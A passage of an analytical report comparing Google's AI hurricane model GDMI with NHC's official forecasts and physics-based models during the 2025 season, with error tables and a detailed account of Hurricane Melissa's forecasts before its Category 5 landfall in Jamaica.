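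*Hurricane Gabrielle* (Blake, 2025), NHC's report on the storm, shows that Google's GDMI had the lowest track errors of any guidance up to 24 hours ahead, but that the official forecast was better at every lead time from 36 hours on. At three days, the official track error averaged 75 nautical miles and GDMI's averaged 92. ECMWF's model also beat GDMI from 36 hours on, though by a negligible margin at five days. GDMI's intensity forecasts were worse than the official ones at every lead time. The Eyewall's review says the Google model "did great" with Gabrielle's track, but NHC's figures support that only for forecasts up to 24 hours ahead.

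### Humberto and Imelda: two storms at once

Humberto formed on 24 September and became a Category 5 hurricane three days later. Hagen (2025) reports in *Hurricane Humberto* that GDMI had the best track forecasts of any model from 12 to 48 hours, and that the US global model, the GFS, generally had the best from 60 to 120 hours. Both beat the official forecast. ECMWF's model, which had done well in Gabrielle, did badly.

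| Average track error three days ahead (nautical miles) | Gabrielle | Humberto |
|---|---|---|
| Google (GDMI) | 92 | 54 |
| Official forecast | 75 | 76 |
| HCCA consensus | 94 | 91 |
| ECMWF | 78 | 142 |
| GFS | 90 | 44 |
| HAFS (version A) | 137 | 91 |
| Number of forecasts | 18 | 11 |

Hogsett says NHC doesn't like to judge a tool by one storm. A forecaster who learned from Gabrielle to trust ECMWF, for example, would have been badly misled a week later. The GFS had smaller three-day errors than GDMI in both storms, but over the whole season its three-day errors were almost twice as large as GDMI's.

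Hagen also notes that GDMI sometimes came too late for the forecasters to use. NHC still lists it as early guidance, so its tables for Humberto compare the forecasters with a model whose output they did not always have in time.

No model predicted how strong Humberto would become. Its winds rose from 60 to 140 knots in 42 hours, and NHC's first six forecasts all peaked at Category 3 or below. GDMI was among the better models for intensity and beat the official forecast at lead times of 24 hours or more, the reverse of its record in Gabrielle. Google's switch to a new tracking program on 25 September, as Gabrielle ended, may have helped. But the old program had also done well with Erin, and storms differ too much for a before-and-after comparison to show whether the switch mattered.

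Imelda developed to Humberto's west. The two hurricanes later passed within 405 nautical miles (750 km) of each other, the second-closest approach of two Atlantic hurricanes on record. Storms this close can alter each other's paths, and the long-range guidance for Imelda split into two groups. One brought it close to the southeastern US coast, and the other took it out to sea. According to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, NHC's first forecast, on 26 September, was nearer to the coast than Imelda's eventual path, although NHC never explicitly predicted a landfall. ECMWF's ensemble was still divided on the 27th. The later instalment of The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* reports that the Google model did very well overall, as did the British model, which had favoured a track further east.

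NHC responded by collecting more data. Several times, a research jet flew around both storms in a single flight, which Reinhart says had never been done before. The flights added observations to the physics-based models. The Google model could benefit only indirectly, through ECMWF's snapshots of the current weather.

On the evening of 1 October, with Imelda's core near Bermuda, the National Hurricane Center described its forecast track as roughly a blend of HCCA and the faster Google model. Forecasters had named the same pair in August, but by October they knew more about the Google model's performance. Over several storms, it had usually been good for the first two days and less dependable after that.

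### Track errors over the whole season

Press reports in November 2025 already rated GDMI highly. Michigan Public (2025) published Franklin's preliminary chart, in which GDMI had the lowest overall track error in the Atlantic. In *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), Local 10 called the model the star of the season and wrote that the GFS had reached new lows. Cangialosi and colleagues published NHC's final figures on 30 March 2026, which replace the preliminary ones and confirm most of what the press reported.

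NHC issued 240 forecasts for Atlantic storms in 2025 (the preview had counted 246), below the long-term average of about 325. The comparison between models includes only some of these, from 193 forecasts at 12 hours to 59 at five days. A case counts only if every model has a forecast for it, and many storms do not last five days.

**Average track error in the Atlantic, 2025 (nautical miles)**

| Forecast | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
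|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (GDMI) | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| HCCA consensus | 20.5 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| TVCA consensus | 23.0 | 36.2 | 60.1 | 98.8 | 139.6 | 189.7 |
| ECMWF | 22.4 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| HAFS (version A) | 27.4 | 45.1 | 71.9 | 107.1 | 145.3 | 180.2 |
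| GFS | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 193 | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

GDMI had the smallest errors up to four days ahead. At five days, HCCA and the official forecast both had smaller errors than GDMI, and ECMWF was level with GDMI. The GFS had much larger errors at long range.

Cangialosi and colleagues write that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, but in their table, GDMI's errors between one and three days ahead were 15 to 18% smaller than the official ones. "Slightly" fits better with their chart, which compares the forecasts by skill, the percentage by which each reduces the error of a baseline formula. At 48 hours, the baseline's error was 191 nautical miles, and the official forecast had a skill of 74% and GDMI 78%. The gap is only four points because both forecasts had removed most of the baseline's error,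 but GDMI's remaining error was about a sixth smaller than the official forecast's.

The pattern was different in the eastern Pacific, where NHC issued 298 forecasts and its own track errors were the lowest ever recorded at every lead time from one to five days.

**Average track error in the eastern Pacific, 2025 (nautical miles)**

| Forecast | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
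| Google (GDMI) | 18.3 | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Official forecast | 18.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| HCCA consensus | 17.9 | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| TVCE consensus | 17.5 | 26.8 | 45.0 | 64.7 | 91.4 | 128.3 |
| ECMWF | 21.1 | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |
| HAFS (version A) | 20.9 | 32.7 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 119.6 | 163.1 |
| GFS | 19.1 | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |
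| Number of forecasts | 180 | 157 | 116 | 87 | 66 | 49 |

Up to a day ahead, GDMI was no better than the official forecast or the consensus models. Its lead then grew, and at four days its errors were 27% smaller than the official ones. In the Atlantic, however, it had almost no lead at four days. Cangialosi and colleagues do not explain the difference, and it may reflect which storms happened to form.

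### The extra day, against models and against forecasters

Google's way of measuring the extra day also works on NHC's figures. GDMI's average error three days ahead was 66.5 nautical miles in the Atlantic, and ECMWF's model reached that error at just under 49 hours. The gain is therefore about 23 hours. Reading between the published lead times in a straight line gives these results for the other forecasts:

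| GDMI's three-day track forecast compared with | Gain, Atlantic | Gain, eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 23 hours | 38 hours |
| HAFS (version A) | 30 hours | 35 hours |
| GFS | 34 hours | 32 hours |
| HCCA consensus | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| Official forecast | 9 hours | 15 hours |

In live use in 2025, GDMI's three-day forecasts had the extra day's advantage over a single physics-based model, but only a nine-hour advantage over NHC's official forecast in the Atlantic. At five days in the Atlantic, GDMI's advantage over ECMWF was less than an hour, and it was behind the official forecast.

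The nine hours remained after forecasters had used the Google model. It is harder to say how much the model had helped them. Official Atlantic track errors between one and three days ahead were 5 to 9% below their 2020–24 average, but the storms were also a little easier to forecast, and skill at 48 hours rose by only one point, from 71 to 72%. The large gains in skill, of six to seven points, came at four and five days, where the Google model had little or nothing to add to the official forecast. The eastern Pacific record is more consistent with the model having helped, because skill there rose by seven points at three days and GDMI was clearly ahead. But those storms were also easier than usual, and nobody has published what the official forecast would have been without the Google model.

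### Intensity, and the difference between error and skill

The Google model's advantage was much smaller for intensity forecasts. In the Atlantic, it was the best individual model at most lead times up to four days and about as accurate as the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, it was less accurate than the official forecast throughout, and the physics-based HAFS models were more accurate than it from 60 hours onward.

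**Average intensity error, 2025 (knots)**

| Forecast | Atlantic 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 120 h | Eastern Pacific 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (GDMI) | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Official forecast | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| HCCA consensus | 9.2 | 14.9 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| IVCN consensus | 9.6 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
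| HAFS (version A) | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| HAFS (version B) | 10.3 | 15.6 | 17.5 | 20.9 | 9.7 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| GFS | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| ECMWF | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |

GDMI beat the forecasters by at most 0.8 knots (less than 1 mph), at 48 hours in the Atlantic, a difference too small for planners to notice. The comparison with the two global models matters more. At 48 hours GDMI's Atlantic error was half of ECMWF's, so forecasters could now get good guidance on both path and strength from one AI model instead of needing two kinds.

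NHC's own record for Atlantic intensity looks contradictory at first. Its errors in 2025 were well above the average of the previous five years, yet Cangialosi and colleagues describe its skill as near an all-time high. Both are true, because skill measures the official error against that of a simple baseline formula, and the formula's error grew even more:

| Atlantic intensity, 48 hours ahead | 2020–24 | 2025 | Change |
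|---|---|---|---|
| Official error | 10.0 knots | 13.7 knots | +37% |
| Baseline formula's error | 16.5 knots | 23.1 knots | +40% |
| Official skill | 39.4% | 40.7% | +1.3 points |

The formula did worse in 2025 because storms such as Erin and Humberto strengthened far faster than a typical storm. The forecasters also did worse, but by slightly less. The difference was larger at five days, where the official error rose by half and the formula's by 90%, so skill rose from 32% to 46%.

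Skill is the better measure of whether forecasting has improved, provided that the formula's errors fairly reflect how hard the storms were to forecast. NHC found that these errors accounted for 50 to 69% of the year-to-year variation in official intensity errors from 1990 to 2009, so the formula is a useful but incomplete gauge of difficulty. People on the coast have to prepare for the actual wind, so the size of the error matters more to them than skill. By that measure, 2025 was a worse year for intensity forecasts, and NHC's 48-hour error exceeded its official target of 10 knots by almost 4 knots.

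### Rapid intensification

Rapid intensification is where the stakes are highest and where GDMI did least to stand out. NHC scores these forecasts with the critical success index:

index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

If forecasters correctly predict six episodes, miss four and raise two false alarms, the index is 6/12, or 0.5. A perfect score is 1. In both basins over 2023–25, for storms that rapidly intensified, the official forecast had a higher index than the models available in real time and correctly predicted a larger share of the episodes.

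The preview has a separate chart for the Atlantic in 2025, on which the official forecast again comes first. GDMI's point nearly overlaps that of HWRF, the older US hurricane model over which Google had claimed a 40-hour advantage in average intensity error. So the AI model's clear lead in ordinary intensity forecasts did not carry over to sudden jumps in intensity. The way NHC used the model probably explains part of this. The chart scores the average of the model's 50 scenarios. If 20 show a storm rapidly becoming a major hurricane and 30 show it barely changing, the average shows moderate strengthening and counts as a miss, though a 40% chance would have been a valuable warning. The model did better in Google's own tests, which used those probabilities.

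Forecasters could look at the individual scenarios, and there is some sign that this helped. According to the preview, AI ensembles and better regional models gave forecasters the confidence to issue more aggressive intensity forecasts. GDMI's own score does not measure this possible benefit.

### Whether the official forecast is still the best

In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett asks the public to focus on the official forecast, saying that analysis over many storms shows it is "the most skillful and consistent" and better than any individual model. For track forecasts in 2025, that claim is wrong in the Atlantic up to four days ahead and in the eastern Pacific from 36 hours onward.

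The claim holds up better over several seasons. In the Atlantic over 2023–25, ECMWF was the best individual model for track, with skill about 5% lower than the official forecast's. The Google model was not in that comparison because it had run live for less than one of the three seasons. The claim also covers intensity and consistency from one forecast to the next. No individual model clearly beat the forecasters on intensity in 2025, and Cangialosi and colleagues give no consistency figure for GDMI.

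Keeping the forecast consistent may have reduced its accuracy somewhat. If a model suddenly moves a storm 60 miles east and turns out to be right, a forecaster who moves the official track 30 miles and waits for the next run will score worse. Over a season of many models, this caution improves accuracy because most sudden shifts partly reverse. Forecasters also could not have known in August that the new model would finish the season ahead, and in some cycles they did not have it in time. I think Hogsett's advice is still sound for the public, who would otherwise have to guess which model to believe, but short-range track errors no longer support it.

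The public sees improvements in the official track partly through the forecast cone, which shows on NHC's maps where the storm's centre will probably go. NHC sizes the cone so that two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years would fall inside. The Atlantic cone for 2026 is 5% narrower at three days and 8% narrower at two. Because 2025 is only one of the five years used to size it, even a large jump in accuracy would take several seasons to show fully on the map.

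### How much 13 storms can prove

The Atlantic had 13 named storms in 2025, five of them hurricanes. The sample is effectively smaller than 240 forecasts, because forecasts issued six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. At long range, a single storm can change the ranking. Blake's comparison includes ten five-day forecasts for Gabrielle, with average errors of about 300 nautical miles for the official forecast and 327 for GDMI. Without those ten, the season's five-day averages would both be about 142 nautical miles, and the official forecast would no longer lead GDMI.

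The three-day result is more reliable. Over the season, GDMI's errors were 18% smaller than those of the official forecasts. They would be 26% smaller without Gabrielle and 17% smaller without Humberto, one of GDMI's best storms. The result also agrees with Google's tests on 2023 and 2024 storms and with NHC's own trials on earlier seasons. It is reasonable to conclude that the model was better than any single physics-based model at predicting tracks up to three days ahead. The season's data are not enough to rank it against ECMWF or HCCA at five days in the Atlantic.

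They also contain few tests of what matters most to disaster planners, a strong hurricane approaching a populated coast. In 2025, for the first time in ten years, no hurricane struck the United States, and most Atlantic storms stayed away from the Gulf and the Caribbean, with Melissa the main exception. The eastern Pacific comparison leaves out Erick, which strengthened much faster than NHC had predicted, because GDMI was not yet available when the storm hit southern Mexico in June.

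The competing models are also changing. During the season, NOAA was running three experimental versions of HAFS, including one that takes in ocean measurements, and Google changed its own tracking program partway through. A ranking from 2025 therefore applies to particular versions of these models. Google's model kept its lead in track forecasts into the next season, at least until 6 September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

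## Forecasting Hurricane Melissa, 21 to 28 October 2025

Melissa became a tropical storm at 06:00 UTC on 21 October, about 510 km south of Port-au-Prince in Haiti, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026), which summarises NHC's final report. Melissa came ashore near New Hope, in southwestern Jamaica, at 17:25 UTC (12:25 local time) on 28 October with sustained winds of 185 mph (160 knots).

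NHC's forecast discussions show how its forecasters used the Google model from one shift to the next. The discussions give wind speeds in knots, with Category 3 starting at 96 knots, Category 4 at 113 and Category 5 at 137.

| Forecast issued (UTC) | Time to landfall | Winds at the time | Highest wind forecast | Google's scenarios, as NHC described them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 Oct, 15:00 | 7.1 days | 45 knots | 70 knots | Most stay in the Caribbean |
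| 22 Oct, 15:00 | 6.1 days | 45 knots | 105 knots | Average turns northeast |
| 23 Oct, 21:00 | 4.9 days | 40 knots | 125 knots | All 50 reach Category 3 or higher |
| 24 Oct, 15:00 | 4.1 days | 40 knots | 130 knots | All 50 reach Category 4 or higher |
| 25 Oct, 15:00 | 3.1 days | 60 knots | 135 knots | About 40 reach Category 5 |
| 25 Oct, 21:00 | 2.9 days | 80 knots | 140 knots | Four-fifths reach Category 5 |
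| 26 Oct, 21:00 | 1.9 days | 125 knots | 140 knots | 48 reach Category 5 |
| 27 Oct, 15:00 | 1.1 days | 145 knots | 145 knots | No count given |

### Why the path was hard to predict

Melissa had almost no air current to steer it. One ridge of high pressure lay to its southeast and another was building to its northwest. Philippe Papin explained in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) that their effects roughly cancelled out. For three days the storm moved at one to three knots, about walking pace.

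Melissa's direction depended on how strong and upright it became. Wind shear, the change in wind with height, tilted the storm so that its upper part sat east of its lower part. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6* (2025), Papin described how the models disagreed about whether it would stay tilted. In the GFS and HWRF, the storm soon stood upright, and the deep westerly winds carried it north or northeast. In ECMWF's model and HAFS, it stayed shallow and tilted, and drifted slowly northwest or north-northwest.

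The path in turn affected the strength. The water south of Jamaica was at 30–31°C and warm to a great depth, so even a storm that hardly moved would not quickly stir up cold water. The longer Melissa stayed offshore, the stronger it could become. An error in forecasting either the path or the strength could therefore cause an error in the other.

Forecasters also had trouble locating the storm's centre. The centre of a disorganised storm can die out and re-form under a cluster of thunderstorms some distance away, and Melissa's did this repeatedly. Each jump gave the next round of model runs a different starting point.

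### 21 and 22 October: the Google model turns the wrong way

The National Hurricane Center's first forecast badly underestimated Melissa's intensity. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025), forecasters Cangialosi and Bucci expected wind shear and dry air to keep the strengthening "slow and steady, not rapid". They forecast winds of 70 knots after five days, but the actual speed was about 120. The GFS and HWRF models predicted that Melissa would move northeast, while others predicted that it would stall or drift west. In most scenarios from the GFS, ECMWF and Google ensembles, it stayed in the Caribbean. The forecasters drew the official track between Google's average and HCCA, the corrected consensus, so the AI model influenced the forecast from the first advisory.

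A day later, Google's average track wrongly turned northeast, as the GFS's did, and many of Google's scenarios hit Hispaniola, the island that Haiti shares with the Dominican Republic. ECMWF's model and most others kept Melissa on a slow north-northwestward course. In *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 5* (National Hurricane Center, 2025), Papin sided with the majority but put the official track slightly east of ECMWF's average, "out of respect of the reliable GDMI aid". Melissa never made the turn and struck Jamaica six days later. A forecaster who had relied only on Google's model, the season's best for track, would have wrongly forecast a turn towards Hispaniola.

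The forecast strength rose quickly during these shifts. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 3* (2025), issued at 03:00 on the 22nd, the five-day forecast was for winds of 75 knots. It rose to 105 knots by 15:00 and 115 by 21:00, because regional hurricane models showed Melissa strengthening fast once its circulation was vertically aligned. Papin forecast weaker winds than those models did, at first because NHC avoids abrupt changes from one forecast to the next. Neither of his discussions that day mentions Google's intensity forecasts.

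### 23 and 24 October: a Category 4 forecast for a weak storm

On the morning of the 23rd, the models' forecast tracks still diverged near Jamaica. ECMWF's passed south of the island, Google's average crossed it, and HMON's passed north, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 9* (2025). Six hours later, Google's average had shifted from the northeastern side of the group of tracks to the southwestern side, close to ECMWF's, while both versions of HAFS had moved the other way. Papin moved the official track only slightly south and described it as a blend of HCCA and GDMI.

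Papin's intensity forecast was much bolder. Melissa had just become less organised, with winds of only 40 knots, yet he forecast that its winds would increase from 60 knots at 36 hours to 115 knots at 72 hours. At five days, he forecast winds of 125 knots, with the storm just off Jamaica's southwestern end. All 50 of Google's scenarios showed a major hurricane, and Papin wrote that his forecast agreed best with GDMI. Some of the regional models predicted even stronger winds.

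In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 11* (2025), the forecaster Beven sorted that night's model tracks into three groups. The GFS and HAFS tracks passed east of Jamaica, and the HWRF and HMON tracks crossed the island. The tracks from Google's model, HCCA and the ECMWF, British and Canadian models passed south of Jamaica and then turned north near or beyond its western end. Beven kept the official track with this last group, and Melissa followed roughly that route.

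By 15:00 on the 24th, an aircraft had found the storm's centre well to the east-southeast of its position the night before. Every Google scenario now reached at least Category 4, and Papin wrote in the National Hurricane Center (NHC)'s *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 13* (2025) that the main doubt was when the rapid strengthening would start. He forecast a 130-knot hurricane near western Jamaica in four days. Ninety minutes later the same aircraft found stronger winds, and NHC raised its wind estimate from 45 to 60 mph in its *Tropical Storm Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (2025).

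### 25 October: from 135 knots to Category 5

Early on the 25th, several models lowered their peak winds because their tracks now reached Jamaica sooner. But Beven's track kept the centre offshore for at least three days, so in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 15* (2025) he forecast a peak of 135 knots, at the high end of the guidance, and warned that Category 5 was possible. Because aircraft radar showed that the storm's mid-level centre was still 20–25 nautical miles from its surface centre, he judged that rapid intensification might not begin in earnest for another 6 to 12 hours.

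On the next shift, the forecaster Berg predicted in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 16* (National Hurricane Center, 2025) that Melissa's winds would rise from 60 to 100 knots within a day. A statistical index based on physics models supported this forecast, giving a very high probability of a 55-knot rise in two days. So did 41 of Google's 50 scenarios, which had Melissa at Category 4 or 5 by Monday afternoon, 27 October.

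Papin's forecast at 15:00 had the same rise to 100 knots in a day and the same peak of 135. In the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), he reported that roughly 40 of the scenarios reached Category 5, but he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty". The models' tracks differed even for the next day. Google's average and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, moved the storm west or slightly south of west, while ECMWF's physics model and HAFS moved it west-northwest, towards Jamaica. Papin gave credence to the AI models because they had been the best track guidance of the season. The storm moved as they had forecast, with its centre travelling about 85 nautical miles west and very slightly south over the next 24 hours, which kept Melissa over deep warm water.

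Six hours later Papin made the first official forecast that Melissa would reach Category 5, with winds peaking at 140 knots in 48 hours. He gave the new evidence in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025). An eye was appearing on satellite images, and a microwave scan had shown a ring that often precedes rapid intensification. The GFS, until then the outlier, now also forecast that the storm would reach Jamaica, and HAFS-A forecast a Category 5 peak. As before, four-fifths of Google's scenarios reached Category 5.

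### 26 to 28 October: Category 5 reaches the coast

Melissa then strengthened faster than NHC had predicted. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 19* (2025) reports that aircraft found 100-knot winds by 03:00 on the 26th, about nine hours earlier than Papin had forecast the previous morning. Twelve hours later the winds were at 120 knots and the strengthening had paused. Both versions of HAFS now forecast Category 5 shortly before landfall. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 21* (2025), Papin still forecast a 140-knot peak offshore, with Melissa weakening to a high Category 4 hurricane by the time it reached the coast. One reason for caution was that very strong hurricanes often form a second ring of storms around the eye, which temporarily weakens the first, and forecasters have little skill at predicting when this will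 happen.

The pause had ended by 21:00, when Papin reported in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 22* (2025) that 48 of Google's 50 scenarios reached Category 5 and that HAFS-B showed a Category 5 landfall. The official track moved slightly west with the track guidance and was again roughly a blend of HCCA and GDMI. At 03:00 on the 27th, in *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 23* (National Hurricane Center, 2025), the forecaster Pasch predicted winds of 140 knots with the centre at Jamaica's south coast.

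At 09:00 on the 27th, the National Hurricane Center classified Melissa as a Category 5 hurricane based on aircraft measurements (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 24*, 2025). By 15:00 its winds were 145 knots, and a NOAA aircraft had left early after severe turbulence in the eyewall. The official track that afternoon combined HCCA, GDMI and the other consensus models, according to the center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 25* (2025).

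Even on the last morning, the intensity forecast was too low. At 09:00 on the 28th, in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 28* (2025), Brad Reinhart estimated the winds at 150 knots and warned that they might fluctuate before landfall. Six hours later, Beven reported in the center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 29* (2025) that aircraft data indicated winds of 160 knots and a central pressure of 892 millibars, the strength at which Melissa made landfall. Google's guidance was by that morning useful mainly for the days after Jamaica, and Reinhart used it to adjust the track three to five days ahead, towards Bermuda and beyond.

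### What 80% and 125 knots measure

Google reports that its model gave an 80% chance of a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead and a nearly 100% chance three days ahead. NHC's official forecast five days ahead was Category 4, with winds of 125 knots, and Reinhart says NHC gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. These figures seem to mean that NHC waited two days to act on the AI model's warning.

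The comparison is misleading because Google's figure is a probability and NHC's is a single best estimate of the wind at a stated time. If Google simply counted scenarios, 80% means that the storm crossed Jamaica with winds of at least 137 knots in 40 of the 50. An official forecast of 125 knots doesn't give the probability of Category 5, and a forecaster can publish it while thinking that Category 5 is quite likely.

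The average of an ensemble can also stay below Category 5 even when most of its scenarios reach it. For example, if one scenario has winds of 145 knots on Monday and 115 on Tuesday, and another has the reverse, both reach Category 5 but their average is 130 knots on both days. Papin's discussion on the 25th fits this pattern. About 40 scenarios reached Category 5, but he described his own forecast, which peaked at 135 knots, as closest to Google's average.

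The published counts only loosely match Google's percentages. NHC's forecasters counted scenarios that reached Category 5 at any point, so the share with a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica could be no larger. They reported four-fifths of scenarios 68 hours before landfall and 48 of 50 at 44 hours. Google therefore reports near-certainty at three days, about a day earlier than NHC's counts show it. The ensemble may have changed sharply in a run between those two NHC discussions, or Google may have defined the event or the lead time differently. At five days, NHC's forecasters reported only that all 50 scenarios showed a major hurricane.

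Even if the 80% figure is exact, one storm cannot show that it was the right probability, because a Category 5 landfall could also have happened if the chance had been 50%. Google's scenarios all start from the same initial conditions, and in Melissa's first days the storm's position and structure were among the main unknowns. The ensemble may therefore have understated the uncertainty. The sudden changes in its forecast track on 22 and 23 October are consistent with that.

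Reinhart's "nearly 3 days" of notice matches the forecast issued at 21:00 on 25 October, 68 hours before landfall, but that forecast placed the Category 5 peak offshore and had the winds falling to 130 knots as the storm neared the coast. On the 26th, Papin still wrote that Melissa would reach Jamaica as a high Category 4. Pasch's was the first official forecast of Category 5 winds at the coast itself, and it gave people in Jamaica only 38 hours' notice.

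The distinction mattered little for most preparations. Papin wrote on 25 October that there was "very little practical difference" between the overall impacts of a Category 4 and a Category 5 landfall, and Beven repeated the point in later discussions. On that view, the most important forecast was the one from 23 October, which gave nearly five days' notice of a Category 4 hurricane at Jamaica's western end.

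### How accurate the forecasts were

NHC's best-known result for Melissa is a track error of 11 nautical miles (20 km) four days ahead. The forecast, issued at 15:00 on 24 October, put the centre at 17.5°N, 78.3°W at 12:00 on 28 October. The advisory for that hour, reprinted in The Daily Herald's *Eye of extremely dangerous Category 5 Melissa approaching western Jamaica* (2025), put it at 17.5°N, 78.1°W. The difference of 0.2 degrees of longitude is 11 nautical miles at that latitude.

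Official forecasts from other days can be scored against the same advisory:

| Official forecast for 12:00 on 28 October | Forecast position | Track error (nautical miles) | Average official error, Atlantic 2025 | Forecast wind (actual: 150 knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five days ahead | 17.7°N, 78.4°W | 21 | 169 | 115 knots |
| Four days ahead | 17.5°N, 78.3°W | 11 | 114 | 130 knots |
| Three days ahead | 17.9°N, 77.2°W | 57 | 81 | 115 knots, inland |
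| Two days ahead | 17.8°N, 77.7°W | 29 | 49 | 135 knots |
| One day ahead | 17.8°N, 77.9°W | 21 | 31 | 140 knots |

All five errors were smaller than the season's average, but the forecast four days ahead was more accurate than those from three, two and one days ahead, so the 11-mile error was partly luck. The official forecast on 25 October had Melissa turning north too soon and already inland by the morning of the 28th, about 50 nautical miles too far east. According to ECMWF's newsletter, its physics ensemble and its AI ensemble made a similar mistake in forecasts from around the 25th, with the storm turning north too early and threatening eastern Jamaica. The large spread among their scenarios did at least show the uncertainty.

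Track forecasts for slow storms also tend to have small errors, because the storms don't go far. Melissa's centre moved only about 230 nautical miles between the forecast on the 24th and the morning of the 28th. A forecast of no movement would have been wrong by that distance, about twice the season's average error at four days. An error of 11 miles is still remarkable by this standard, particularly when some models predicted that the storm would pass east of Jamaica.

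In Reinhart's verification of all the Melissa forecasts, the average official five-day track error was about half the 2020–24 average. GDMI was the best track model. Its forecasts were "comparable to or slightly better than" the official ones and considerably better than those of every other individual model. The official intensity forecasts had smaller errors than all guidance, including GDMI, up to 96 hours ahead. They were still too low at the coast, where the five-day forecast was 35 knots below the actual wind.

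People preparing for a storm also need to know when bad weather will begin, and forecasts of this were less successful. In the first advisory, on Tuesday the 21st, NHC expected Melissa to pass very near Jamaica by Thursday. On Thursday it warned that strong winds and flooding rains could begin on Friday or Saturday, and on Friday it changed this to Saturday or Sunday. The damaging weather began on Saturday night. Each change gave people more time, but they had to decide how fast to prepare without knowing that the forecast would change.

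### How much the Google model contributed

Forecasters used Google's model, GDMI, in most of the official track forecasts, usually blended with HCCA, and it finished as the best individual model for track. It helped most from the 23rd onward, when it joined the group of models that took the storm south of Jamaica, and on the 25th, when both it and AIFS correctly forecast that the storm would keep moving west in the short term.

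Forecasters' judgement mattered most on 22 October, when they gave limited weight to the turn towards Hispaniola in Google's forecast. Over the whole storm, though, their track forecasts were at best about as accurate as GDMI's. GDMI was more useful to them because they could use other models to recognise its bad runs.

It is harder to establish how much the model contributed to the intensity forecast. Judging by the reasons NHC published, regional physics models showed rapid strengthening first, and on the 23rd some of them predicted a stronger storm than the official forecast did. Google's ensemble then added support. When all 50 scenarios produce a major hurricane, a forecaster has more reason to predict one from a ragged 40-knot storm. HAFS alone would have been a poor basis for a warning to Jamaica, because on the night of the 23rd it predicted that Melissa would pass east of the island.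 The Google model predicted both a very strong hurricane and a path near western Jamaica.

WeatherNext Cyclones probably had little to do with Papin's change to a Category 5 forecast on 25 October. Four-fifths of its scenarios reached that category both before and after the change, while the satellite images, the GFS track and the storm's strengthening had changed. The increase was also small, from 135 to 140 knots, but it made news because it crossed the Category 5 threshold.

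Unlike the AI model, radar flights could show whether the storm was still tilted, and Beven used them to estimate when it would start to intensify. The estimate was roughly right, as Melissa's winds increased from 60 knots at 15:00 on 25 October to 80 knots six hours later.

Papin deserves much of the credit he has received for the forecasts, since he wrote the crucial ones on the 23rd, 24th and 25th. But the forecast of very rapid strengthening on the 25th was a team effort. Six hours before Papin, Berg had published a forecast of the same 40-knot rise in a day, and Beven had already forecast the 135-knot peak. The official intensity forecasts were more accurate than every model's, including those of the models these forecasters relied on, which is good evidence that their judgement improved the forecasts. The Google model's exact contribution is unknown, both for Melissa and for the season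 as a whole.

### Which records and firsts are claimed

Melissa was the strongest hurricane on record to strike Jamaica, according to The Watchers' summary of NHC's report. Its wind speed at landfall tied the Atlantic record held by the Labor Day hurricane of 1935 and Dorian in 2019. Its peak wind speed of 190 mph tied the Atlantic record set by Allen in 1980. One gust, at 252 mph, was the strongest that a dropsonde (an instrument released from an aircraft) has measured in a tropical cyclone.

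Reinhart says that NHC predicted rapid intensification with "exceptionally long lead time", and that it forecast Melissa's peak strength at landfall better than it had for other recent Category 5 storms. He does not call either a first or attribute either to the Google model. Papin made the first official forecast that Melissa would reach Category 5, 18 hours after Beven had first raised the possibility in that day's discussions.

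## What Jamaica did before landfall, 21 to 28 October 2025

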